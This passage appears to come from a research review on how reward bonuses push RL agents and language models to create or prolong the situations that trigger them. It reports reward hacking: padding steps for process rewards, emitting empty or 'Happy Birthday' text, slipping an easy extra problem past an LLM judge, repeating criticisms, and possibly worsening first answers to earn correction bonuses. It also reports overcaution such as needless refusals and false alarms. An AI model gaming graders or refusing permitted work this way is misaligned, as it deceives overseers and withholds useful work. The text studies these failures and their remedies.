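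50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).

If it breaks the rule, it also cuts the wood, sells both and misses one bonus:

50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.

If it stays with the bandits, it tries to escape 15 times, until the damage reaches its maximum and costs it 50:

r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying beats cutting wood when r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, that is 103.14. Obeying beats staying when the bonuses from the five extra steps are worth less than the job, which requires

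r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) = 59.99.

No bonus can be above 103.14 and below 59.99 at once. The returns for a few sizes of bonus show what happens instead.

| Bonus r | Obeys the rule | Cuts the wood | Stays with the bandits | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 143 | −10 | Cuts the wood |
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 | Cuts the wood |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 | Stays |
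| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 | Stays |

The merchant does best by cutting the wood if the bonus is at most about 74, and by staying in the dangerous area if the bonus is higher. A merchant that stays collects 15 bonuses for not cutting wood, even though the area has no trees.

The lower limit of 103.14 assumes that the merchant loses the bonus only for the step on which it cuts the wood. Taken literally, though, a rule like "never cut wood" stays broken once the agent has broken it. If the bonus stopped for good at that point, a bonus of about 22 would be enough to protect the tree, which is well below 59.99. But once the bonus r is above about 21.6, the merchant does better by wasting one turn on a failed escape before fighting and doing its job, because the extra bonus outweighs the one-step delay to its other rewards. So a bonus large enough to protect the tree would still give the merchant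 a reason to stall, although it would now reach the market eventually.

Neufeld and colleagues grant that a different discount factor γ might solve the problem, but point out that a designer may already have tuned γ for the main task. In their example, a bonus of 78 would only just work at γ = 0.8. At γ = 1, the usual choice in training language models, no bonus would work, because it would have to be both above 150 and below 40.

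They also saw this behaviour, which AIhub calls "procrastination", when they trained an agent with the original bolt. The agent prolonged its runs to collect more of the bonus and got stuck in cycles. They report this in one sentence and give no counts, so the arithmetic supports the argument better than the observation does.

De Giacomo and colleagues' framework lets the designer avoid this problem by writing the end of the episode into the rule, so that the agent earns the bonus once, at the end, if it has kept the rule throughout. In the merchant example with γ = 0.9, a single bonus of 200 on the last step would make obeying worth 145, cutting wood 143 and staying with the bandits 31. Waiting only delays the bonus, so the merchant has no reason to do it. But once an agent has broken the rule, a single bonus gives it no reason to keep the rule for the rest of the episode. The agent also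 gets feedback only at the end, which slows learning.

### Penalising violations only

In Neufeld and colleagues' version of the restraining bolt, the designer describes what breaking the rule looks like (here, the merchant is at a tree and cuts wood) and attaches a negative reward to it. A step without a violation earns nothing extra, whether or not a trigger is present. The idea comes from the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a statement that failing to fulfil it necessarily brings a sanction.

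With a penalty p for cutting wood, obeying is worth 75, cutting the wood 143 − 0.66p, and staying with the bandits −10. Obeying is best for any p above 103.14, the same threshold as before, but p now has no upper limit. An episode with no violations earns only the task reward, so the agent gains nothing by making the episode longer.

They also reset the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, it would stay in its "broken" state once the agent had broken a rule, and the agent would go on losing reward whatever it did next. In their account, the merchant would then not have avoided a second dangerous area.

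They trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of rules and chose the penalties by trial and error. One set banned entering dangerous areas (penalty 5) and required the merchant to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there (penalty 120). The merchant handed over its goods in the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the next. A rule requiring it to reach the market by sunset (penalty 50) led it to take a shorter, less profitable route.

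The remaining set of rules banned cutting wood, at a penalty of 100, but permitted it while the merchant was carrying none. Neufeld and colleagues represented the permission as a reward of 100. This brings back a positive reward, but the agent can earn it only on a step that also incurs the penalty, so the two cancel out. A reward larger than the penalty would be a bonus for getting into the permitted situation. In training, the merchant cut wood once and then stopped, as intended.

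The paper shows each of these results as one route on one map, with no matching run of the original bolt. The results show that penalties can produce the intended behaviour, but they don't measure how much more often a bonus would fail.

### Ranking the rules and computing the penalties

Trial and error becomes harder as the rules multiply and start to conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), which won a distinguished paper award at the AI conference IJCAI, treats each rule as a separate objective. The agent learns a separate estimate of future violations for each rule. The designer only has to rank the rules, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking.

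They call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any rule from any state, and they prove that such a policy minimizes the discounted number of violations of every rule. One exists if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the rules at once. This condition excludes dilemmas, in which keeping one rule means breaking another. If the designer ranks the rules, the condition is no longer needed, because some policy always does as well as possible on the top rule, then as well as possible on each lower rule without doing worse on the rules above it. They also prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is of this kind.

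These guarantees cover only optimal policies, and training may not reach one. When every route involves some violation, "as low as possible" is still above zero. The count is also discounted, so it depends on when violations happen. At γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations 20 and 21 steps later count as 0.23 in total. An agent can therefore lower its count by delaying a violation, even if it then commits two.

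The merchant's rule to reach the market before sunset ranked above its rule to avoid dangerous areas. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked rule has the larger penalty because a penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking that rule, and the second dangerous area lay on a route with more resources. The trained merchant went through the dangerous area that blocked its way and avoided the other. For the pair of rules about bandits, the algorithm found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, compared with the 5 and 120 that Neufeld and colleagues had earlier chosen by hand.

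Finding the two penalties for the deadline problem took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even on a small map.

The merchant went in circles in this study too. When its only rule was the ban on dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. It had no bonus to collect, but every way to the market led through a dangerous area, and the penalty for entering one outweighed what it could earn on the other side. For the tests with the bandit rules, Neufeld and colleagues used a setting that forces the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so that it wouldn't get trapped around its home. An agent that goes in circles may be earning a bonus or avoiding a penalty, and an observer needs to know the reward to tell which. A later section covers these side effects of penalties.

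### Penalties in Pac-Man

The merchant's learning method stores a value for every action in every state, which is practical only in small worlds. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, applied the penalties to agents that use neural networks, in the arcade game Pac-Man. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) had already punished rule-breaking in that game with an earlier method. In the new study, Pac-Man moves through a small maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets that make the ghosts temporarily edible. The agent gets 200 points for eating a ghost and 500 for winning, and loses 1 for every step.

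A "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. Without it, an agent trained with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action, ate 3.7 of a possible four ghosts per game and won 84% of its games. With a penalty for each ghost eaten, it ate 0.009 per game and won 93%. Its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. Eating 3.7 fewer ghosts, at 200 points each, would alone lower the score by about 740 points, so the agent scored slightly more from the rest of its play. It showed no sign of stalling, but the penalty of 1 per step would have discouraged stalling under any design.

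Permission to eat the blue ghost did not make the agents chase it much more. The DQN agent ate it 1.90 times per game with the permission and 1.85 times with no rules. The PPO agent, trained with a method that adjusts the policy directly, ate it 0.73 times with the permission and 1.82 times with no rules, probably because it had trouble telling the two ghosts apart.

Conflicting rules gave worse results. A "hungry" rule required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and outranked the vegan rule. The agent trained with PPO broke the hungry rule in 4% of games, ate about one ghost per game and won 82% of the time. The agent trained with DQN broke the hungry rule in 41% of games, ate a ghost in at most 9% and won only 18%. In about half of its games, then, it neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry rule, so its score must have stayed below 100. Neufeld and colleagues do not report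 whether the agent was stalling or dying early, and only stalling would count as prolonging. Either way, the figures show that an agent can avoid a penalty tied to a deadline by failing to make progress.

They also gave up the strict ranking of rules. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose top rule is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Instead, they searched for suitable penalties by training agents under 100 different settings for each set of rules and scoring the results. For the vegan rule, they chose a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost.

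Training failed on the conflicting rules when the agents learned from images of the screen instead of a prepared description of the game. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty, and they suggest adapting potential-based shaping to help. Shaping would suit this problem because it helps the agent discover sooner that the penalty makes the rule worth obeying, without changing which policy is best.

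They did not train a Pac-Man agent with a compliance bonus, so the experiment shows that penalties can work in a larger world, but not that a bonus would have failed there. They warn that a 2024 method by Xiao, Li and Wang, which rewards a neural-network agent for complying with a temporal-logic rule, could lead to the same procrastination, but they did not test it. Pac-Man would also be a convenient place to look for agent-caused triggers. The ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so a bonus for each step spent near an edible ghost without eating it would give the agent a reason to eat power pellets.

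## Do language models add steps or mistakes to earn more credit?

A language model can use more or fewer steps to solve a problem, and it can write a wrong answer and then correct it. Some developers reward each step that passes a check, and some reward a model for correcting its own mistakes. In both cases the model can create more chances to earn reward, as the merchant could by staying with the bandits. Several experiments found that models wrote more steps, or fewer, when the reward favoured it. Only one found that a model's first answers got worse when correcting them earned more, and it used a very small model.

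### Scoring every step

Checking the final answer gives a model one reward per solution, regardless of length. A process reward model scores each step instead. Developers often train it on solutions whose steps people have marked as right or wrong. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most widely used collection, PRM800K, has 800,000 marks covering about 12,000 problems.

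Each step is then a small trigger, because writing it gives the model a chance to pass the check. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. If every correct step scores 0.9, a correct solution in five steps earns 4.5, and the same solution spread over ten steps earns 9. The model fully controls the number of steps, and an extra step carries no penalty until the solution reaches the length limit.

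In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used its step scores to train language models on about 8,000 competition mathematics problems. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training. When the researchers added up the step scores, training broke down at round 25 (each round is one batch of problems followed by an update), and by round 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. Also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the breakdown.

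The model learned to write preliminary thinking without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues use a nine-step answer to a question about rotating a complex number to explain why.

| Step | Kind | Score | This score plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 |
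| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Training credits each step with the total in the last column. Step 4 scored 0.90, but its credit is negative because mistakes follow it. The update therefore makes the thinking more likely and every step of the solution less likely. Stopping after step 3 would have earned the model slightly more, 2.71 instead of 2.54. Replacing the solution with three more thinking steps with the same scores would have brought the total to 5.42.

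Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw a plainer form of padding when they trained the same model with two other kinds of step score. In both runs, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. The answers became very long and came close to the maximum on a measure of repetition. The reward models scored repeated steps like new ones, even though the repetition was useless.

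### Removing the reward for extra steps

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Developers already use the minimum when choosing the best of several finished answers with a process reward model. Adding a step can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution doesn't increase its reward. The worst step and all the steps before it get the worst step's score as credit, and later steps get zero.

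To avoid rewriting their training code, the researchers approximated the minimum by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight and then adding up as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + exp(−r₂/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)].

T is set to 0.1, so in the nine-step answer, the step that scored −0.70 gets more than five times the weight of the one that scored −0.53. The steps with positive scores get almost no weight.

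With this change, training stayed stable for over 200 rounds. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent, for the best version saved during each run.

| Model | Before training | Final-answer checks only | Worst-step scores only | Worst-step scores, plus final-answer checks on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
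| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with step scores also matched the accuracy of final-answer checks on one benchmark in about 30% as many rounds, which is why developers want step scores.

Reporting only the best saved version leaves out what happened later in training. In every run that relied on step scores alone, the model eventually learned another exploit. In one, at round 270, the reward rose sharply while correct answers became rare. Models using this kind of exploit wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and therefore scores a harmless opening without information about whether anything follows it.

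Taking the minimum probably contributes, because every further step is another chance of a low score, so a model can gain by stopping early. In the nine-step answer, the three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the whole attempt. Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding safe steps, but a model can still gain by omitting risky ones. Final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems counteract this, since an empty answer fails them. Even so, when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in one such run, training collapsed at round 365, just after the model had begun to write long, repetitive answers that passed the final check.

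Zhang and colleagues kept the sum but changed the scores so that none can be positive. Their reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The step's reward is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t)).

A step that is certainly right earns 0, and any doubt makes the reward negative. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step solution earns −0.10 and a twenty-step solution earns −0.20. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right, so the model gains by raising that probability, not by writing more steps. Zhang and colleagues derived this reward from potential-based shaping. They don't reset the potential to zero at the end, so the final estimate still rewards a solution that looks correct.

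Without any final-answer checks, their model scored 77.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 71.6% when trained with ordinary step scores and 76.0% with the minimum. It solved 13 of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME competition, compared with three with ordinary step scores and eight with the minimum. Training with the minimum gave slightly better results on a 2023 competition. The answers did not become repetitive. In principle, this reward also favours short answers, because an empty answer would earn 0, the highest possible total, unless the reward model classifies it as a failure.

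### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues saw models both split their steps and merge them, depending on the formula. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems with GRPO, taking 16 attempts at each. A second language model acted as judge. It wrote out its reasons, marked each step as correct or incorrect, and gave a verdict on the whole solution. One formula combined the two kinds of judgement:

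reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Using the share of correct steps avoids the most obvious problem with a sum, because a solution without errors earns the full 0.4 at any length. But a flawed solution can still gain from extra steps. If two steps out of 19 are wrong, the share is 89.5%. If the model adds 20 easy steps, it rises to 94.9%.

The average number of steps and the reward both rose throughout training. On one problem, the model used 19 steps at round 80 and 39 by round 270. By then it was breaking simple additions into several calculations. Of the formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one gave the lowest test accuracy. The model was splitting its task like the office worker with the ten order forms, so a more accurate judge would not remove the gain from splitting.

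Another formula gave +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, divided by the number of steps. Each step's credit was its own reward plus all later ones. In a correct solution with four steps, the credits are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, before the usual adjustment for the average. If the model puts the whole solution into a single step, all of it gets a credit of 1. Models trained this way began to write everything inside one step marker. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they subtracted an average reward for every step, which penalised answers with more steps. Their model ended up writing a single, extremely long step.

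The number of steps rose under a formula that favoured splitting them and fell under formulas that favoured merging them, which is good evidence that the reward caused the change. A tendency for models to write more during training would not explain the fall. Rahman and colleagues controlled the problem by adding penalties tied to the number of steps, or by rewarding only the judge's final verdict.

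Models could also exploit the final verdict. At first, they could write several final answers, and they learned to add an unrelated problem that they could already solve. The judge then marked the added problem and gave full reward. With two versions of the judge, this took 50 to 100 rounds, and accuracy on the real problems dropped to nearly zero. The model was supplying its own easy work, like the vacuum cleaner that brings in a load of dirt, but here the judge also had to mistake one problem for the other. Rahman and colleagues closed the loophole by rewarding a response only if it contained exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

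### Making more criticisms

Criticism offers a similar opportunity, because a critic can always raise another point. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that compare two responses, write criticisms of them and choose the better one. Such models often choose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave flawed criticisms in 26% of the cases where its choice was right. The researchers therefore also rewarded criticisms that matched those of a human reviewer.

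They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's criticisms that the model also made. Recall never goes down when a model adds a criticism. Suppose the human made two criticisms. A model that makes two, one of which matches, has a recall of 0.5. A model that makes ten, two of which match, has a recall of 1, even though the other eight match none of the human's. During training, the model learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose.

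The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model that makes two points now scores 0.5 and the one that makes ten scores 0.33. But in long training runs, the model learned to repeat the same criticism, apparently because the program that compared the texts counted each copy. The researchers had to instruct the program to check for repetition first. They describe both episodes briefly and give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

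*What Broke & Why* describes the same divergence in a run where a model earned separate points for good behaviour and for right answers. By training step 1,302, the model's total points were still rising while its accuracy fell. The paper recommends giving the behaviour points only when the answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues adopted that rule for their criticisms. The rule stops a model from collecting those points for wrong answers, but a right answer with ten criticisms can still earn more than one with two if the score counts the extra ones. A model that guesses between only two responses will also be right half the time, and can then collect the points.

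### A bonus for correcting a mistake

A model can earn a bonus for correcting itself only if it first makes a mistake. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used such a bonus in a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question and then, whether or not it was right, reads the same instruction, which says there might be an error and asks the model to correct it if there is one. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, solved 52.6% of test problems from the MATH collection on its first attempt but only 41.4% after reviewing its work. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

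Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach it to correct itself. Rewarding right answers led the model to make its first answer as good as it could and then leave it alone. Kumar and colleagues wanted to make revision more attractive, so they added a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set α to 10. If the model collected all of these rewards as one total, it would earn the following.

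| First answer | Second answer | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is right both times does the job best but earns only 2, while one that makes a mistake and then corrects it earns 11. The bonus penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one, so a model can't gain by switching back and forth over several attempts. With only two attempts, though, it can start with a wrong answer and avoid that penalty.

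Whether the model has a reason to do so depends on how much of the later reward training credits to the first answer. If a discount factor γ applies to the second answer's reward, the first answer's credit is

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

For a given r₂, getting the first answer right changes the model's total reward by 1 − γα. When γα is greater than 1, the model earns more by getting the first answer wrong. With α = 10, this happens for any γ above 0.1. This threshold follows from the formula for the bonus, and Kumar and colleagues did not test it.

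In practice r₂ depends on the first answer, because a model that is right can repeat itself, while a model that is wrong may fail to find the error. With γ = 1 and α = 10, a wrong first answer earns 11 if the model corrects it and nothing if it doesn't. Being right twice earns 2, so a wrong first answer earns more on average if the model corrects more than two in eleven such answers, or about 18%. After training, Kumar and colleagues' models corrected 14.5% of their wrong first answers on MATH and about 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Those were genuine mistakes, and a model would presumably find it much easier to correct an answer that it could have got right to begin with.

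### Crediting only the immediate reward

Kumar and colleagues avoided the incentive by setting γ to 0. Training then credits the first answer with r₁ alone, so a mistake can only lower its credit. The second answer gets

r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 10r₁.

r₁ is fixed before the model writes its second answer, so the term −10r₁ is a constant and cancels out. With γ = 0, the bonus in effect makes a right second answer count eleven times as much as a right first answer. This gives the model a strong reason to correct mistakes without giving it a reason to make them.

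A drawback of this protection is that the first answer gets no credit for helping the second, such as by setting out the working so that an error is easy to find. That matters little when each answer has its own reward. But in a long task, early actions such as reading the instructions or looking for the right file may earn nothing, and the method would not train a model to take them unless someone rewarded them directly. The method also needs a clear boundary between the mistake and the correction. Kumar and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes corrected itself in the middle of an answer. If a developer gave the whole answer a bonus for such a correction, the model could again gain by writing an error first.

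Selecting between versions of a model can restore the incentive, as Krueger and colleagues found with their outer loop. Kumar and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, the selection would have favoured versions that were often wrong at first and right afterwards, even though no single update favoured this pattern.

They also tried one setting in which the first answer did get credit for the second, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. The model again stopped revising its answers. γα is 0.8, below the threshold, so a right first answer still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one for the same r₂. The test therefore can't show what a model would do if a wrong first answer earned more credit. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, γα would be 8, and a right first answer would lower the credit by 7.

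### Did the first answers get worse?

On MATH, training with SCoRe raised the accuracy of the model's first answers from 52.6% to 60.0%, whereas learning to make mistakes on purpose should have lowered it. The improvement alone doesn't rule out some deliberate mistakes, since training could have improved the model's mathematics enough to outweigh them. But Kumar and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus, and its first answers were right 60.0% of the time too. Its second answers were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% with the bonus, so the bonus helped the model revise without making its first answers less accurate.

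On HumanEval, the share of correct first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%. That is a difference of two problems out of 164, well within what chance could produce. There is also no programming figure for a version trained without the bonus. Since γ was 0, the arithmetic gives no reason to expect deliberate mistakes in either case.

Kumar and colleagues also noticed that their trained model tended to show more steps in some calculations. They think the extra steps made a right answer more likely. Training did not reward the steps themselves, so a longer solution is not in itself a sign of padding.

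### A small model that did get worse

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, give an explicit warning about bonuses for improvement. If a model's reward is only the difference r₂ − r₁, they write, it may intentionally make its first answer worse to increase the difference. They credit SCoRe's penalty for changing the first answer too much with preventing this. The same penalty made training collapse in the small models they were using, so they looked for a different reward. They gave some weight w to the first answer:

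reward = (r₂ − r₁) + w × r₁.

They call this weight γ, but it doesn't discount later rewards. Their method credits the whole reward to both answers, so the first answer benefits from a later improvement. If answers are either right or wrong, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer | Second answer | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
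| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cho and colleagues trained a model at different values of w and tracked its rewards on programming problems. They report that at w = 0, training increased the difference "often by deliberately decreasing" r₁. At w = 1, where a wrong first answer neither raises nor lowers the reward, the model didn't learn to correct itself. They chose w = 0.5.

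This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a model making mistakes so that it can correct them. However, the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small, and the evidence consists of learning curves. These can show first answers getting worse under a reward that favours this, but not that the model worsens them "deliberately". Supporting that claim would require showing that the model could still answer the same questions correctly when it had only one attempt. The result is relevant even without such evidence, because an agent can learn to cause triggers without a plan.

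At w = 0.5, the model still earns twice as much for correcting a mistake as for being right both times. Despite this incentive, its first answers on the programming test MBPP were about as good after training as before. The trained model got 45.0% of its first answers right and 54.2% of its second, while the original model had scored 43.8% with three examples in its prompt. The version from which training started had scored only 9.0% on first answers, but that figure is misleading because the researchers tested it without examples.

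Their other figures suggest why. After a right first answer, the trained model's second answer was also right 96% of the time. After a wrong one, it was right 20% of the time. A right first answer therefore came with a 76-point better chance of a right second answer. Counting that benefit, getting the first answer right is worth

0.76 − (1 − w),

which is +0.26 at w = 0.5 and −0.24 at w = 0. This matches what Cho and colleagues saw, though it is only a rough calculation, since it applies rates from the model trained at w = 0.5 to a different run.

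The calculation also shows how the protection could fail in a more capable model. Much of the 76-point difference exists because some problems are easier than others, so the model tends to get the same ones right both times. On a problem it can solve, a capable model could earn 1 instead of 0.5 by writing a wrong answer and then the right one, with almost no risk. A weight of 0.5 that is safe for a model that seldom recovers from its mistakes is therefore less safe for one that can recover at will.

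### Rewarding reflection

Developers still use rewards of this kind. *M3-AD* (2026) trains models to spot defects in photographs of factory products. The model makes a first prediction, may reflect on it, and then gives its final prediction. For a response that includes reflection, one part of the reward is

| First prediction | Final prediction | Reflection reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
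| Right | Right | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The negative rewards are meant to discourage needless reflection. But a model that reflects earns 1.5 more for correcting a wrong first prediction than for being right from the start. The separate accuracy reward doesn't offset this, because the final prediction is the same in both cases. If skipping reflection earns 0, correcting a mistake still earns 1 more than predicting correctly without reflecting. The training method is a version of GRPO, which normally credits the whole response, so the wrong first prediction would be rewarded too.

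The model also gets examples to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. For 70% of the images that a larger model had misjudged, these examples include reflection, to teach the model to reflect on an error and then correct it. The model therefore practices writing a wrong first prediction followed by a right one. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a few examples of cheating were enough to make two models start cheating.

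None of this shows that the *M3-AD* models make mistakes on purpose. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.3%, but it could have reached the same figure by being right from the start or by correcting itself later. Comparing its first predictions with those of a copy trained without the reflection reward would show whether the reward led to more initial mistakes.

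## Does rewarding refusals and clarifying questions produce too many of them?

A model that gets a bonus for correcting mistakes can make more mistakes to correct, but it can't create more dangerous requests to refuse, because users write the requests. In training on single answers, the main way left to collect more of a refusal bonus is to relabel harmless requests as dangerous. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, and they measure it by giving a model harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting the refusals. They also need to test the model on dangerous requests, since a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

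To show that a bonus causes needless refusals, a developer has to compare training runs that differ only in the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did this for a close relative of refusal, the answer "I don't know". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty λ. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering earned on average

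0.701 − 0.299λ.

Answering scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" as long as the penalty λ is below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, answering would lose 2 on average. In both runs at that penalty, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems, although it had been able to solve most such problems. With a penalty of about 3, "I don't know" still had a slight advantage at the start, but the model kept answering in the only run at that penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the model's accuracy rising quickly enough during training to make answering worthwhile.

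This reward has no bonus for declining, but adding λ to all three of its values gives λ for "I don't know", 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The shared addition cancels out in training, so a penalty for bad answers can produce as much needless caution as a bonus for declining. When the user supplies the prompt, caution depends on how the reward for declining compares with the reward for trying to answer.

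### False alarms that earn nothing

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models to judge whether short Python functions are correct or buggy, a task closer to telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. To call a function buggy, the model must give an input on which it fails, and it earns a reward r if a checker confirms the failure. Calling the function correct earns a smaller reward b without any check. Half of the functions are correct. These have no failing input, so calling one buggy earns nothing.

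Before this training, two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, recognised 80% and 74% of the correct functions as correct. In one pair of runs, the average reward for trying to find the bug in a buggy function was twice the reward for calling the function correct, and the two shares hardly changed, ending at 79% and 78%. In another pair, it was three times as large, and the shares fell to 45% and 52%. The models in that pair raised false alarms on about half of the correct functions and lost b each time.

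They did so because training on one example also shifts a model's answers to similar ones. Updates on the buggy functions made the models more likely to answer "buggy" in general, while updates on the correct functions had the opposite effect. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated from measurements taken before training that the first effect would outweigh the second at a reward ratio of about 2.2, which fits all four runs.

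A model can evidently learn to relabel other cases as triggers even when doing so lowers its reward. A large bonus for handling real triggers changes how the model treats everything that resembles them. A more accurate grader would not have helped here, because the grader already scored every false alarm correctly.

### Cases where no refusal is due

If every request in training is dangerous, a model that refuses everything gets as much reward as one that refuses only what it should, so the reward can't teach the difference. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov left the correct functions out of the training data. The coding model flagged 92% of buggy functions after 10 steps, but after 30 steps it called none of the correct functions correct.

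Adding harmless requests to reduce over-refusal can make a model stop refusing for a while. When training included correct functions and kept the same rewards, the model flagged only 26% of buggy functions after 10 steps, because the correct functions pushed it towards answering "correct". In runs with these rewards, the flagging rate fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who adds harmless requests therefore needs to track both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance throughout training.

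### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which scores how safe and useful the answer is and gives no reward for refusing in itself. The change matters most for requests that could serve good or bad ends, such as a question about how a virus spreads, where a general answer is harmless but a detailed one may not be.

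Suppose a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on safety and from 0 to 1 on usefulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

| Request | Full answer | General answer | Refusal with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Could serve good or bad ends | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Dangerous | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

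A refusal earns the same small reward for every request, so it is the best choice only when every more useful answer is unsafe. The best response to a dangerous request earns 0.2, compared with 1 for a harmless request, so a model that could influence what users ask would earn less by leading them towards dangerous requests. A milder form of relabelling remains possible, because the model earns more by being vague if the grader mistakes harmless detail for dangerous detail.

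Under a plain refusal bonus, a model in a long conversation could in principle go beyond relabeling by hinting at a forbidden topic, waiting for the user to ask about it, and then declining. No model appears to have done this in a published experiment. That is only weak evidence that models wouldn't, because testing for it would require a bonus for refusing, a conversation of several turns, and training that credits the earlier hint for the refusal. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, for example, used single answers.

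### What a question is worth

A model can create its own chances to ask questions, since it can ask what the user meant, or whether to go ahead, at any point in a conversation. If each question earns a fixed reward, asking five questions earns five times as much as asking one, whatever the user replies. The alternative is to reward each question according to how much the reply changes what the model does.

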